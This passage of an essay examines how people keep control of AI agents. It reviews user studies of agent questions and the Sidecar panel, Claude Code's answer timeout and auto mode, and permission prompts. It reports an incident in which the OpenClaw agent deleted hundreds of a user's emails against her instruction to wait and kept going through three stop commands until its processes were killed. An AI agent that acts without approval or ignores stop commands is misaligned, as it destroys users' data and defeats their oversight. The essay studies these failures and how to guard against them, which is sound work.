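People rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative variable or statistical model. An agent that asks "Is this all right?" therefore relies on users to think of alternatives, which most won't do.

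The experiment made deference look as harmful as possible because the single analysis the agent showed was always extreme. Had it been typical, people who followed it would have ended up close to the middle anyway. The study also can't show whether participants reached a better answer, since there was no single correct analysis.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a side panel built by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Sidecar reads an agent's work as it appears and lists decisions that the user never specified, along with ideas to explore. In one example, a user asks for an app to organise shared meals, and the panel shows that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes per guest. The user can ask about the formula in the panel and prepare an instruction for the agent, but the panel can't change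 the agent's work itself.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half of them built small web applications and half made short videos. The table gives their median ratings on a seven-point scale and the share of waiting time they spent on other browser tabs.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
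| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Waiting time on other tabs | 35% | 13% |

Six participants found decisions they did not want while the agent was still working. One of them realised from Sidecar's panel what kind of game the agent was building, and stepped in to change it. Without Sidecar, the same person did not understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen.

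Participants did not always welcome more information. A designer who could not program saw questions about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent, but she wanted to know why it had chosen a certain font and spacing. Others felt overwhelmed when new suggestions arrived while they were still considering the previous ones. The sample was small, and five participants said novelty had affected their interest. Most results are participants' own ratings, and Pu and colleagues did not measure whether the finished apps and videos were better.

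The methods in both studies made people think harder, which limits how often a designer can use them. An extra 138 seconds may be worthwhile for one plan, but would add almost two hours if repeated for 50 command prompts. Neither study tested dangerous commands, so neither shows that offering alternatives would help people catch them. The studies support the narrower use of asking users about goals and preferences that only they know.

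Auto mode may work against that use because, according to Anthropic, it also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. Anthropic's experiment is a good reason to have software check for dangerous commands, but not to have the agent ask fewer questions about what the user wants.

### When the system does not wait

All these forms of asking depend on the agent waiting for the user's answer. For a time, Claude Code could go ahead with some questions unanswered. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer describes pausing to think about a multiple-choice question and then finding that the agent had picked an answer and started work. This happened three times before he found the cause, a new feature that let the agent continue if the user did not answer within 60 seconds.

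*I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) presents the feature as useful for someone who leaves the desk and doesn't want the work to stop. But it turns a question into a level 6 decision, and the developer did not know that the question had a time limit. Anthropic changed the default so that questions wait for an answer, and users can now switch on a time limit.

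A more serious case occurred in February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, was using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to sort her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to," according to her account on the blog of the programmer Willison (2026). The agent began deleting messages without her approval.

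Yue saw this on her phone and asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands to clear out old mail. It stopped only when she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down all its processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

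Yue's explanation was *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had gained her trust by working well for weeks on a test inbox, but that inbox was too small to reveal the fault.

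Decision-stage control assumes that the operator can judge the options, that the system's advice is useful and can be checked, and that the system will wait for a decision. Yue knew her own email and could have judged a list of suggestions, but the system acted without waiting for her to choose. The F/A-18 shootdown was similar in Hawley's account, since the officer expected the launchers to get ready but hold fire.

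Yue's instruction was only text in the conversation, so it stopped working when the text disappeared. A permission prompt is safer in this respect, because the program that runs the model holds back the command until the user answers, whatever text remains in the conversation. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar weakness to the one in Yue's case. If a user writes "don't push", meaning don't upload the changes, the automatic check will block uploads, but it relies on rereading the conversation each time, so compaction can remove the instruction. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to add a rule to the program's settings that blocks the command in every mode. An email program could similarly let the agent read messages but not delete them until the user has approved the list.
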